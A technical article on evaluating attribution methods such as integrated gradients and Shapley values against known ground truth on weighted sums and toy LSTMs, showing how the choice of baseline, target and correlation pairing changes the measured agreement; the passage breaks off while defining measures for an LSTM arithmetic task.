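# Testing attribution methods on toy LSTM and Transformer models with known answers, and how the baseline changes the scores

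## Attribution scores and tests with a known answer

An attribution method takes one output of a model and gives each element of the input a score for how much it contributed to that output. For a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the elements are words, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the words. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ as a list of numbers $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline. Attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. A network can't run without an input, so the baseline is the input used to represent the cause's absence.

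Nobody knows the right attribution scores for an ordinary network. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the heatmap marked "charles" as a trigger for a yes/no answer. The researchers interpreted this as an undesirable correlation the network had learned in training. They may well be right, but a faulty method applied to a sensible network could produce the same heatmap.

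The usual checks do not establish whether attribution scores are correct. A researcher can alter the highest-scoring elements and measure how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because the altered input resembles nothing in the training data. Comparing a photograph's heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object fails when the network uses the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. Methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

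Attribution scores can be checked on a toy task, because whoever designs the task or the network can work out beforehand which elements matter. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) argues for testing methods only on networks whose behaviour is fully understood.

### LSTMs and Transformers

Most of these tests use one of two kinds of network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, the cell state $c_t$, from step to step. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with its own previous output $h_{t-1}$ to compute three gates and a candidate value:

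$$i_t=\sigma(W_i x_t+R_i h_{t-1}+b_i),\qquad g_t=\tanh(W_g x_t+R_g h_{t-1}+b_g)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have the same form as the input gate $i_t$, with their own weights. The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every gate between 0 and 1, and tanh keeps the candidate between −1 and 1. The update is then

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate fixes how much of the old memory survives and the input gate how much of the candidate enters. With both gates near 1 the cell simply adds up the candidates, which makes it a counter. The standard version in Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, has extra "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates; Hao leaves them out.

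Two features of these equations matter for attribution. First, a sigmoid or tanh unit saturates near its limits, meaning that its curve is almost flat and its gradient (the rate at which its output changes with its input) is close to zero. Second, a gradient travelling back along the cell state is multiplied by $f_t$ at every step, so a forget gate near zero nearly eliminates the gradient for everything earlier on that path.

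The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, has no such chain. It turns each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) into a vector, its embedding, and handles all positions at once. From each vector it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ then receives a weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{out}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

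Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The first formula is a softmax, so the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. Since nothing in this sum depends on word order, Vaswani and colleagues add a position vector to each embedding. They also mask tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. A token whose embedding is replaced with zeros still gets a positive weight, because an exponential is never zero and the position vector remains.

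Sundararajan and colleagues object to using attention weights as attributions because, in an LSTM with attention, a token also influences the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. In a Transformer, information also bypasses the attention step, because each layer adds its input to its result.

### Formulas for the scores

Let $f(x)$ be the output to be explained, usually the score of one class before the network converts scores into probabilities. The simplest attribution is saliency, the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, sometimes squared or in absolute value. Gradient × input is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Occlusion replaces one element with its baseline value and records the change:

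$$\text{Occ}_i=f(x)-f(x_1,\dots,x'_i,\dots,x_n)$$

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. For a highly nonlinear LSTM translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 points.

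The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who turn up. An employee's share is the rise in profit when that employee joins, averaged over all orders of arrival. For a model, $v(S)$ is the output when only the elements in $S$ are present:

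$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v\big(B_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_{\pi,i}\big)\Big)$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ elements. The sum runs over the $n!$ orders $\pi$ in which they can arrive, and $B_{\pi,i}$ is the set of elements that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. An embedded token is a vector, so Hao adds up the scores of its entries to get one score for the token.

IG and the Shapley value satisfy completeness, which means that their scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. For IG this follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $f$ along the line is $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and its integral from 0 to 1 equals both the total change in $f$ and the sum of the IG scores. For the Shapley value, the steps in any single order of arrival sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, and averaging over orders preserves this sum. Scores from saliency, gradient × input and occlusion need not sum to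 this difference.

The table shows how much the five methods' scores can differ on small functions. The first two functions come from Sundararajan and colleagues, and the product comes from Sarpong and Commey. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2, baseline 0 | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), baseline (0, 0) | x₁x₂ at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | x₁x₂ at (1, 1), baseline (1, 0) |
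|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| IG | 1 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| f(x) − f(x′) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column shows saturation: the function has already flattened out at the input, so the gradient does not reflect the change that came before. In the second, both complete methods give scores that add up to the same total but split it differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one split to the other "somewhat subjective". The last two columns differ only in the baseline.

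Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^n$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 elements. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gathered several approximations under the name SHAP. The simplest samples random orders. Their Kernel SHAP evaluates the model on a sample of masks, each marking some elements present and the rest absent, and fits a linear function to the outputs by weighted least squares. The fitted coefficients are the scores. The weights are largest for masks that keep very few elements or nearly all. For example, with four elements, a mask that keeps one or three has weight ¼, and a mask that keeps two has weight ⅛. When the function is fitted to all possible masks, the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly.

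Deep SHAP works backwards through the network, combining Shapley values for its small components. This is fast but only a heuristic on complex architectures. A later variant, Gradient SHAP, averages IG over randomly drawn baselines. This calls for caution because IG and the Shapley value can differ even with two inputs, as in the min column. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is outside this family, passes the output score backwards through the layers by fixed sharing rules and needs a special rule wherever an LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal.

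### Kinds of baseline

A fixed baseline is a single reference input. In Shapley terms,

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing elements. Common choices are all zeros, the mean of the data and, for text, a padding token (a filler symbol that brings short sequences up to length). Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline at which the output is near zero and which carries no signal. For text they recommend the all-zero embedding, though they concede that it corresponds to no valid input. Their reason is that unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings after training.

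The meaning of a zero baseline can also depend on an arbitrary coding choice. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender among its features. For the same person, the zero baseline gives being male a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1. The mean baseline removes that discrepancy but represents someone half male and half female, who never occurs in the data.

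Another option is to compute the scores once for each of many baselines from a distribution $D$ and average them:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\,[\phi_i(x;x')]$$

Two further kinds change $v$ instead. An interventional baseline draws the missing elements independently of those present, and an observational baseline draws them conditionally on those present:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'_{\bar S}\sim p(x_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

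*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional Shapley values equal the average of the Shapley values computed with fixed baselines from the same data. The values then sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over those baselines. The original Deep SHAP used the mean input as a single baseline, which gives the same values for a linear model but not in general.

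Interventional and observational Shapley values differ when elements are correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the example $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, so the observational values of $v$ are $v(\{2\})=2+3\rho$ and, by the same reasoning, $v(\{3\})=3+2\rho$. Averaging over the two orders in which $x_2$ and $x_3$ can be added gives $2+\rho/2$ for $x_2$ and $3-\rho/2$ for $x_3$. If the model drops $x_3$ and computes $x_1+2x_2$, $x_3$ still gets an observational score of $\rho$.

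This happens on real data too. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. Observational scores for the other seven were not zero, while a fixed baseline gave them exactly zero. This counts against observational scores in a test of whether scores reflect what a network computes. Observational scores do avoid impossible inputs, whereas fixed and interventional baselines can splice together sequences that no training set would contain. But they are hard to estimate because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. This is less of a problem on a toy task, since the researcher wrote the program that generates the data.

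Papers use these terms differently. The kind called interventional here is called "marginal" in the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, "random baseline" in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), and "Random Baseline Shapley" in Sundararajan and Najmi. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses "interventional" for draws that follow a causal structure. Many papers also call rival methods baselines. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) lists IG itself among its "attribution baselines", and Greff and colleagues use the word for the standard LSTM against which they compare variants. Others use "baseline" for the level that guessing would reach. It is clearer to call that level the random control and keep "baseline" for the reference input.

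### Three strengths of ground truth

Ground truth is the attribution an element should receive, known from the design of the task or network. The easiest kind to create is a cue planted in the data. The researcher decides which elements determine the label, trains a model, and expects high scores on those elements. This is also the weakest kind, because a model can succeed without using every informative element. If two words always occur together and either one is enough to predict the label, a network may use only the first. The test would then penalize a method that correctly gives the second word a score of zero.

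A gene experiment in the 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues shows the problem. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, to predict the response. Ranking genes by observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional ones. But any of the 40 that the Lasso had dropped had no effect on the model's output, so an interventional score of zero was correct for the model. Chen and colleagues describe the observational scores as true to the data and the interventional scores as true to the model. Only being true to the model matters when testing whether a method explains a network.

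In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) train small "grey-box" networks to tell well-formed strings of an artificial language from minimally corrupted ones, and keep training until accuracy is 100% on both the training and the test strings. They also use "grey box" for tests with planted cues, but the requirement of perfect accuracy is a good reason to keep the two apart. They argue that only the rules of the language solve the task completely, so a network with perfect accuracy must have learned them. This inference is strong, but perfect accuracy on strings like those in the test set is little evidence of how the network answers on the half-blank strings that a baseline creates.

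Hao sets every weight of an LSTM by hand, so we know, rather than infer, that this white-box network is sensitive to the features that matter. However, such a network may differ from any that training would produce, for instance in how heavily its gates saturate. Even complete knowledge of a function doesn't always determine a single correct set of attribution scores. For example, the table above has three different answers for $x_1x_2$. Tests on white-box networks are most convincing when they check for a property that any sensible definition of attribution would require, such as a score of zero for an element the network ignores.

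### Measures of agreement

When the ground truth is a list of numbers $g_1,\dots,g_n$, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation between it and the scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

The bars denote means. The result runs from −1 to 1 and stays the same if all the scores double or all rise by the same amount. Spearman correlation applies the formula to ranks instead of values, so only the order counts. Scores of (1, 2, 9) against a ground truth of (1, 2, 3) have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.92. If every element has the same true score, both measures are undefined because the ground truth doesn't vary. The $n$ pairs can be the elements of one input or a single element followed across many inputs. The choice matters because a change of baseline can alter one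 correlation and leave the other unchanged.

Often the ground truth is only the set of elements that matter. In that case, the researcher takes the $k$ highest-scoring elements, commonly by absolute value, and counts how many belong to the true set. Precision is that count divided by $k$, and recall is the count divided by the size of the true set. The two are equal when $k$ equals the size of the true set.

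These figures mean little unless they are compared with those for random scores. A random ranking has an expected correlation of 0 with any ground truth, but its expected precision is the share of true elements in the input, which is 4% for 40 genes in 1,000 and 50% for a four-token string in which two tokens matter. The average relative rank that Jumelet and Zuidema use, which ranges from 0 to 1, is about 0.5 for random scores.

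## How the baseline changes the correlation in a weighted sum

The simplest sequence task with a known answer is a weighted sum. The input is a sequence of $T$ numbers, and the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t x_t$$

with weights $w_t$ that the researcher chooses. Nothing here saturates, the elements don't interact, and there is no training to go wrong. Any effect of the baseline on a measured correlation must therefore come from the definitions.

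The gradient with respect to $x_t$ is $w_t$ everywhere, so saliency is $w_t$ for every input. IG multiplies the average gradient, which is also $w_t$, by the element's distance from its baseline value $b_t$. For the Shapley value, adding element $t$ to any set $S$ replaces $b_t$ with $x_t$ and leaves the other terms alone:

$$v(S\cup\{t\})-v(S)=w_tx_t-w_tb_t$$

This increase is the same for every $S$, so averaging over orders doesn't change it. IG and the Shapley value therefore give the same score:

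$$a_t=w_t(x_t-b_t)$$

Occlusion gives the same formula, because it is the case in which $S$ contains all the other elements. Gradient × input gives $w_tx_t$, which is the formula with a baseline of zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference activation back through the network, and a common version of LRP also reduce to $w_tx_t$ on a linear model with a zero baseline.

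Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the attribution $w_tx_t$ is correct only for a baseline of zero, and that the complete solution is the family $w_t(x_t-b_t)$, where $b_t$ is the baseline. The zero baseline is easy to miss because $w_tx_t$ looks like the obvious answer. They argue that the attribution task is ill-defined until someone picks a baseline, even for a model this simple.

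### Three candidates for the true importance

Suppose each element is drawn independently and uniformly from 1, 2, 3 and 4, so its mean is 2.5. Let the weights be $w=(4,3,2,1)$ and the input $x=(1,2,3,4)$, which gives an output of 20. The table shows the IG and Shapley scores for four baselines, each with the same value at every position.

| Baseline | Scores | Sum of scores | Correlation with the weights |
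|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | (14, 13.5, 11, 6.5) | 45 | 0.94 |
| 0 | (4, 6, 6, 4) | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 3, 4, 3) | 10 | −0.75 |
| 2.5 | (−6, −1.5, 1, 1.5) | −5 | −0.94 |

Every row is exact, and every row sums to the change in output from the baseline to the input. Yet the correlation with the weights runs from almost 1 to almost −1. The reason is that a constant baseline $b$ subtracts $b$ copies of the weights from the scores $w_tx_t$. In this example $w_tx_t$ happens to have no correlation with $w_t$, which leaves a short formula:

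$$r(b)=\frac{-\sqrt5\,b}{\sqrt{4+5b^2}}$$

The correlation approaches 1 as the baseline falls and −1 as it rises. Attribution scores for trained networks also depend on the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues measured this effect in a climate regression, and Jumelet and Zuidema measured it on formal languages.

As in the gender example, recoding the input moves the zero baseline. If a programmer stores the values 1 to 4 as 0 to 3 and adds 10 to the output, the function stays the same. But zero now represents the value previously stored as 1, so the correlation drops from 0 to −0.75.

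The weights, which measure how much the output changes per unit change in each element, are only one possible ground truth. Another is $w_tx_t$, the contribution compared with an element of zero, and a third is $w_t(x_t-2.5)$, the contribution compared with an average element. The next table gives the correlation of each kind of score with each of these targets.

| Score | Target $w_t$ | Target $w_tx_t$ | Target $w_t(x_t-2.5)$ |
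|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 0 | −0.94 |
| IG or Shapley value, baseline 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.34 |
| IG or Shapley value, baseline 2.5 | −0.94 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Absolute value of the row above | 0.77 | −0.62 | −0.93 |

The scores for the two baselines correlate at only 0.34, although neither set contains an error. A researcher who compared IG with a zero baseline to SHAP with a mean baseline would mistake the effect of the baselines for a disagreement between the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues warn against such comparisons for this reason.

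*InstaSHAP* (2025) traces part of the confusion to the fact that a linear model can be read either through its coefficients, as a local gradient, or as a sum with one contribution, or height, per feature. The paper argues that SHAP measures heights, so tests that treat its scores like gradients are "ill-posed". The table supports this, since saliency gets a perfect score when $w_t$ is the ground truth, while two exact attributions get 0 and −0.94.

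The weights are a correct target if every element lies exactly one unit above its baseline, because then $w_t(x_t-b_t)=w_t$. The designer of a toy task can therefore remove the ambiguity in advance, for example by coding present elements as 1 and absent ones as 0, and testing on a sequence of all ones with a zero baseline.

Targets built on the mean also have a drawback, because they can give a score of zero to a feature that the model uses. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose height and weight both equal the average in the data. With a mean baseline, both features score zero. This is correct as a comparison with an average person, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores height and weight.

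The mean also affects the constant term of an explanation. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score as $w_t(x_t-\mathbb{E}[x_t])$ and set the constant to the model's intercept, which is correct only when $\sum_t w_t\mathbb{E}[x_t]=0$. In the example, the intercept is 0 and the scores sum to −5, but the output is 20. The constant must therefore be 25, the output for an average input.

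### What the sign means

Taking absolute values changes the correlation with the weights from −0.94 to 0.77. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, describe taking absolute values as common practice but object that this discards information. They want the sign to show the direction in which a change in the feature moves the prediction. For example, if a larger hippocampus makes a network more likely to classify a brain as healthy rather than as showing Alzheimer's disease, the hippocampus should have a positive score for "healthy".

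In a weighted sum, the sign of the score is the sign of $w_t$ times the sign of $x_t-b_t$, so it shows the direction of the input's effect only when the input is above the baseline. With the mean baseline, the first element of the example scores −6 because its weight is large and its value is below average, yet raising that value would raise the output. Similarly, if a linear model has a positive weight on hippocampal volume, a patient with a small hippocampus would get a negative score for "healthy" on that feature. The gradient gives the direction of the effect whatever the baseline.

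Taking absolute values of the scores is reasonable when the target is itself a magnitude, such as $|w_t(x_t-2.5)|$. When the target is signed, it can greatly lower the correlation. In the last row of the table, taking the absolute values of scores that match the third target exactly changes the correlation from 1 to −0.93.

### Tests that remove elements

A researcher who wants to avoid choosing a target can use the deletion test, which replaces the elements one by one, starting with the highest score, and adds up the outputs after each replacement. A lower total counts as better. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of replacement determines which method scores best, even on a linear model.

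If the test replaces elements with zero, the best order is that of $w_tx_t$. In the example, this order leaves outputs of 14, 8, 4 and 0, a total of 26. The order of the weights leaves 16, 10, 4 and 0, a total of 30. Gradient × input, occlusion and IG with a zero baseline therefore beat saliency. (The paper's appendix gives IG as half of $w_tx_t$. That is a slip, since the scores would then sum to half of the change in output, but the ranking stays the same.)

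Picard and colleagues then consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each element instead, and conclude that saliency is now optimal. They are right that only the weights matter, because the expected change for each element is $w_t/2$ regardless of the element's value. But their proof reverses the order. The noise has a positive mean, so each step raises the output on average when the weight is positive, and starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest total. In the example, the expected total is 95 when starting with the largest weight and 90 when starting with the smallest. Saliency would be optimal if the noise had a negative mean. With this correction, the result depends even more on the replacement, since changing only the sign of the noise can turn the best order into the worst.

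The problem also occurs in nonlinear models. Picard and colleagues used the deletion test to score more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network, and found that the ranking depended on what replaced the deleted pixels.

### One position across many examples

The correlations so far ran over the four positions of one sequence. For a single position followed across many sequences, the score in example $n$ is

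$$a_t^{(n)}=w_tx_t^{(n)}-w_tb_t$$

With a fixed baseline, the last term is the same in every example, so it doesn't affect the Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean. Suppose the first element takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four sequences. Its scores are (4, 8, 12, 16) with a baseline of 0 and (−6, −2, 2, 6) with a baseline of 2.5, and the two lists correlate perfectly.

Spearman correlation is just as stable, but cosine similarity is not, because it doesn't subtract the mean. For the two lists above, it is only 0.41. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) uses both measures, along with Euclidean similarity, to compare explanations with the true importance scores of logistic regression and naive Bayes models. Taking absolute values also changes the correlation, since it turns the second list into (6, 2, 2, 6), whose Pearson correlation with the first is 0.

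The shift also matters if the baseline changes from one example to the next. Suppose that a program draws a new baseline for each example, independently of the input, and that the baseline has the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the input. The target $w_tx_t$ has variance $w_t^2\sigma^2$, and the score $w_t(x_t-b_t)$ has variance $2w_t^2\sigma^2$. Their covariance is $w_t^2\sigma^2$, because the baseline is independent of the input. The correlation is therefore

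$$r=\frac{w_t^2\sigma^2}{\sqrt{w_t^2\sigma^2\cdot 2w_t^2\sigma^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

An exact method loses almost 0.3 of its correlation to noise from the baseline. Averaging the scores over $K$ independent baselines divides the baseline's variance by $K$, which gives

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/K}}$$

The correlation is 0.82 with two baselines, 0.95 with ten and 0.99 with 50. Gradient SHAP, also known as Expected Gradients, averages over baselines in this way, and *FRInGe* (2026) credits it with reducing the dependence on any single baseline. For the weighted sum, however, many baselines are unnecessary if every example uses the same ones. Their average is then a constant, and the correlation is 1 even with a single baseline.

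A third option is to put all positions of all examples into one list. The constant shift no longer cancels, because $w_tb_t$ differs between positions. With a mean baseline, the scores in the example have a variance of 9.375, all of it from variation within positions. With a zero baseline, the differences between the positions' average scores add another 7.8125. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then $\sqrt{9.375/17.1875}\approx0.74$, compared with 0.34 in the sequence above and 1 for a single position.

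### Averages over a dataset

Researchers often average an element's scores over a dataset to measure its importance. With a mean baseline, the signed scores average to zero because $x_t-\mathbb{E}[x_t]$ does. The average absolute score is $|w_t|$ times the average distance of $x_t$ from its mean, so it ranks elements by $|w_t|$ if that distance is the same for all of them.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a logistic regression to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its inputs came from GPT-2 Small, a small language model, through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features that are mostly zero. SHAP, IG and the gradient times the distance from the baseline gave identical scores on this regression, as the derivation above shows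 they must.

They then raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the difference between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" (the first minus the second) changed. The table shows the Spearman correlations with this change across 116 features.

| Score | Size of the change | Signed change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, IG and gradient × (input − baseline) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
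| Weights of the logistic regression | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The attributions track size better and the weights track direction better, so neither score is better overall. Much of the result for direction follows from the formula. Each attribution was a signed average over 2,000 sentences, and its baseline was the mean of 100 other sentences from the same dataset. The attribution therefore equals the weight times the difference between two sample means, and the sign of that difference is mostly chance. The weights have an advantage in this test because raising a feature moves the regression's output in the direction of that feature's weight. The figure of −0.054 is therefore little evidence against SHAP or IG on individual sentences, and Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scores for single sentences tracked direction better than averaged ones. Their ground truth also came from GPT-2's output rather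 than the regression's, so even an exact attribution for the regression might not match it.

### A task on which the methods disagree

IG and the Shapley value agree on a weighted sum because each element's effect does not depend on the others. They differ on the maximum of two numbers, as they did on the minimum. One example is $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (3, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0).

Saliency is (1, 0), because a small change in the smaller number has no effect. IG gives (3, 0), because $x_1$ is the larger number at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the maximum from 0 to 3 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it raises the maximum from 0 to 2 and $x_1$ adds 1. The averages are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

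The Shapley value splits the first two units equally, because either number alone could have supplied them, and gives the last unit to $x_1$. Lundberg and Lee sort the inputs to compute such values for $M$ numbers in time proportional to $M^2$, rather than $M2^M$ with the general formula. Sundararajan and Najmi relate IG to a different rule from economics, the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs. The Aumann–Shapley method increases all the elements together in tiny steps, whereas the Shapley value switches each one on in a single step.

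Whether IG and the Shapley value disagree depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 1), $x_2$ is larger on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and $x_1$ is larger on the second half, so IG gives (1.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley value. With a baseline of (2.5, 2.5), both methods give (0.5, 0). An experiment with one of these baselines would show the methods agreeing exactly, even though only one of them gives $x_2$ a nonzero score when the baseline is zero.

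The correlation can also be high when IG and the Shapley value give different scores. If two lists each contain two unequal numbers, their correlation is always 1 or −1, and here it is 1 even with the zero baseline. With a third number, so that the input is (3, 2, 1), IG gives (3, 0, 0) and the Shapley value is about (1.83, 0.83, 0.33), but their correlation is still 0.94.

### How large a correlation chance can produce

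On a short sequence, the correlation between random scores and the ground truth can be far from its expected value of 0. Suppose neither the ground truth nor the scores contain ties, and every order of the scores is equally likely. Let $g_i$ and $a_i$ now be the ranks minus their mean. Both lists then have the same sum of squares, $Q$, and the Spearman correlation is $\sum_i g_ia_i/Q$.

In a random order, each $a_i$ has variance $Q/T$. Since the $a_i$ always sum to zero, a high rank in one place makes a high rank elsewhere less likely, and any two have covariance $-Q/(T(T-1))$. Adding up all the terms gives

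$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i g_ia_i\Big)=\frac{Q^2}{T}+\frac{Q^2}{T(T-1)}=\frac{Q^2}{T-1}$$

so the standard deviation of the correlation is $1/\sqrt{T-1}$. For a sequence of 10 elements it is 0.33, and for four elements it is 0.58. The same formula holds for the Pearson correlation when a random shuffle assigns a fixed set of scores to the positions. The 0.77 for absolute scores looks less impressive in this light: of the 24 ways to arrange those four scores, four do at least as well, or one in six.

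The random control varies less on longer lists. For the 116 features of Xie and Al-Moubayed, the standard deviation is 0.09, so 0.256 and 0.410 are well outside the range of chance, while −0.054 and 0.096 are within about one standard deviation of zero. Averaging over $M$ sequences divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt M$, so it falls to 0.03 for 100 sequences of 10 elements. This works only if each sequence gets a fresh random order. Otherwise, a method that always favours late positions would score −1 against the weights (4, 3, 2, 1) on every sequence, and averaging would not reveal that it had ignored the input.

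### What to report with a correlation

A correlation between attributions and a ground truth can't be interpreted without four pieces of information:

- the target, such as $w_t$, $w_tx_t$ or $w_t(x_t-\mathbb{E}[x_t])$
- whether the scores and the target are signed or absolute
- the baseline, including whether it changes between examples
- the pairs that enter the correlation: the positions of one sequence, one position across examples, or everything pooled

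In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey already ask authors to state the baseline and whether the scores are signed. They also hold that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that both use the same baseline and the same notion of an absent feature. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage of a method, because it makes clear which question the scores answer. Authors also need to state the target and which pairs of values they correlate. In the example, IG is exact, but its signed scores with a baseline of 0 correlate at only 0.34 with a target that has a baseline of 2.5, measured over the four positions of a single sequence. Without these details, a reader could take the 0.34 as evidence of a poor method.

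## An LSTM that adds or subtracts two numbers

An attribution method that is exact on a weighted sum may still fail on an LSTM trained to do arithmetic, because the LSTM's gates multiply signals together at every step. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained very small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers, then checked whether attribution scores recovered those numbers.

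### The task and the networks

The task is a variant of the adding problem, a standard test of long-range memory from 1996. In the usual version, each step has a number between 0 and 1 and a marker, which is 1 for the two numbers the network should add and 0 for the rest. *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (2016) describes a simple solution in which a single memory unit grows by ReLU(number + marker − 1) at each step, so it sums only the marked numbers.

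The markers make the right scores unclear. For a marked 0.7 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives 0.35 each to the number and the marker, IG gives 0.29 and 0.41, and occlusion gives 0.7 to both. Arras and colleagues removed the markers for this reason and used the row in which a number appears to show whether it counts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.9&0&0.6&0\\0.7&0.5&0&0.8&0&1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

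Each column is one step. The two numbers in the top row, $n_a$ and $n_b$, are relevant, and the bottom row holds distractors. The correct output here is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. The expected scores for the relevant numbers are $n_a$ and $n_b$ for addition, and $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for subtraction. The expected score for every distractor is zero.

Arras and colleagues drew numbers with absolute values between 0.5 and 1, using both signs for addition but only positive numbers for subtraction. They trained the networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. Each LSTM had one memory cell and a linear output without a bias, for a total of 17 trainable parameters. Only about half of the training runs on addition and a third of those on subtraction converged. The researchers kept 50 networks per task, all with a mean squared error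 below $10^{-4}$ on the test set, so the networks' errors can explain very little of the results that follow.

### Three measures

Let $R_t$ be the score of step $t$, summed over its two entries. The first measure is the correlation across test sequences between $R_a$ and $n_a$, and likewise between $R_b$ and $n_b$. Like any correlation that follows one quantity across examples, it ignores a constant offset. The second is the share of the total absolute score that falls on the two relevant steps:

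$$\frac{|R_a|+|R_b|}{\sum_t|R_t|}$$

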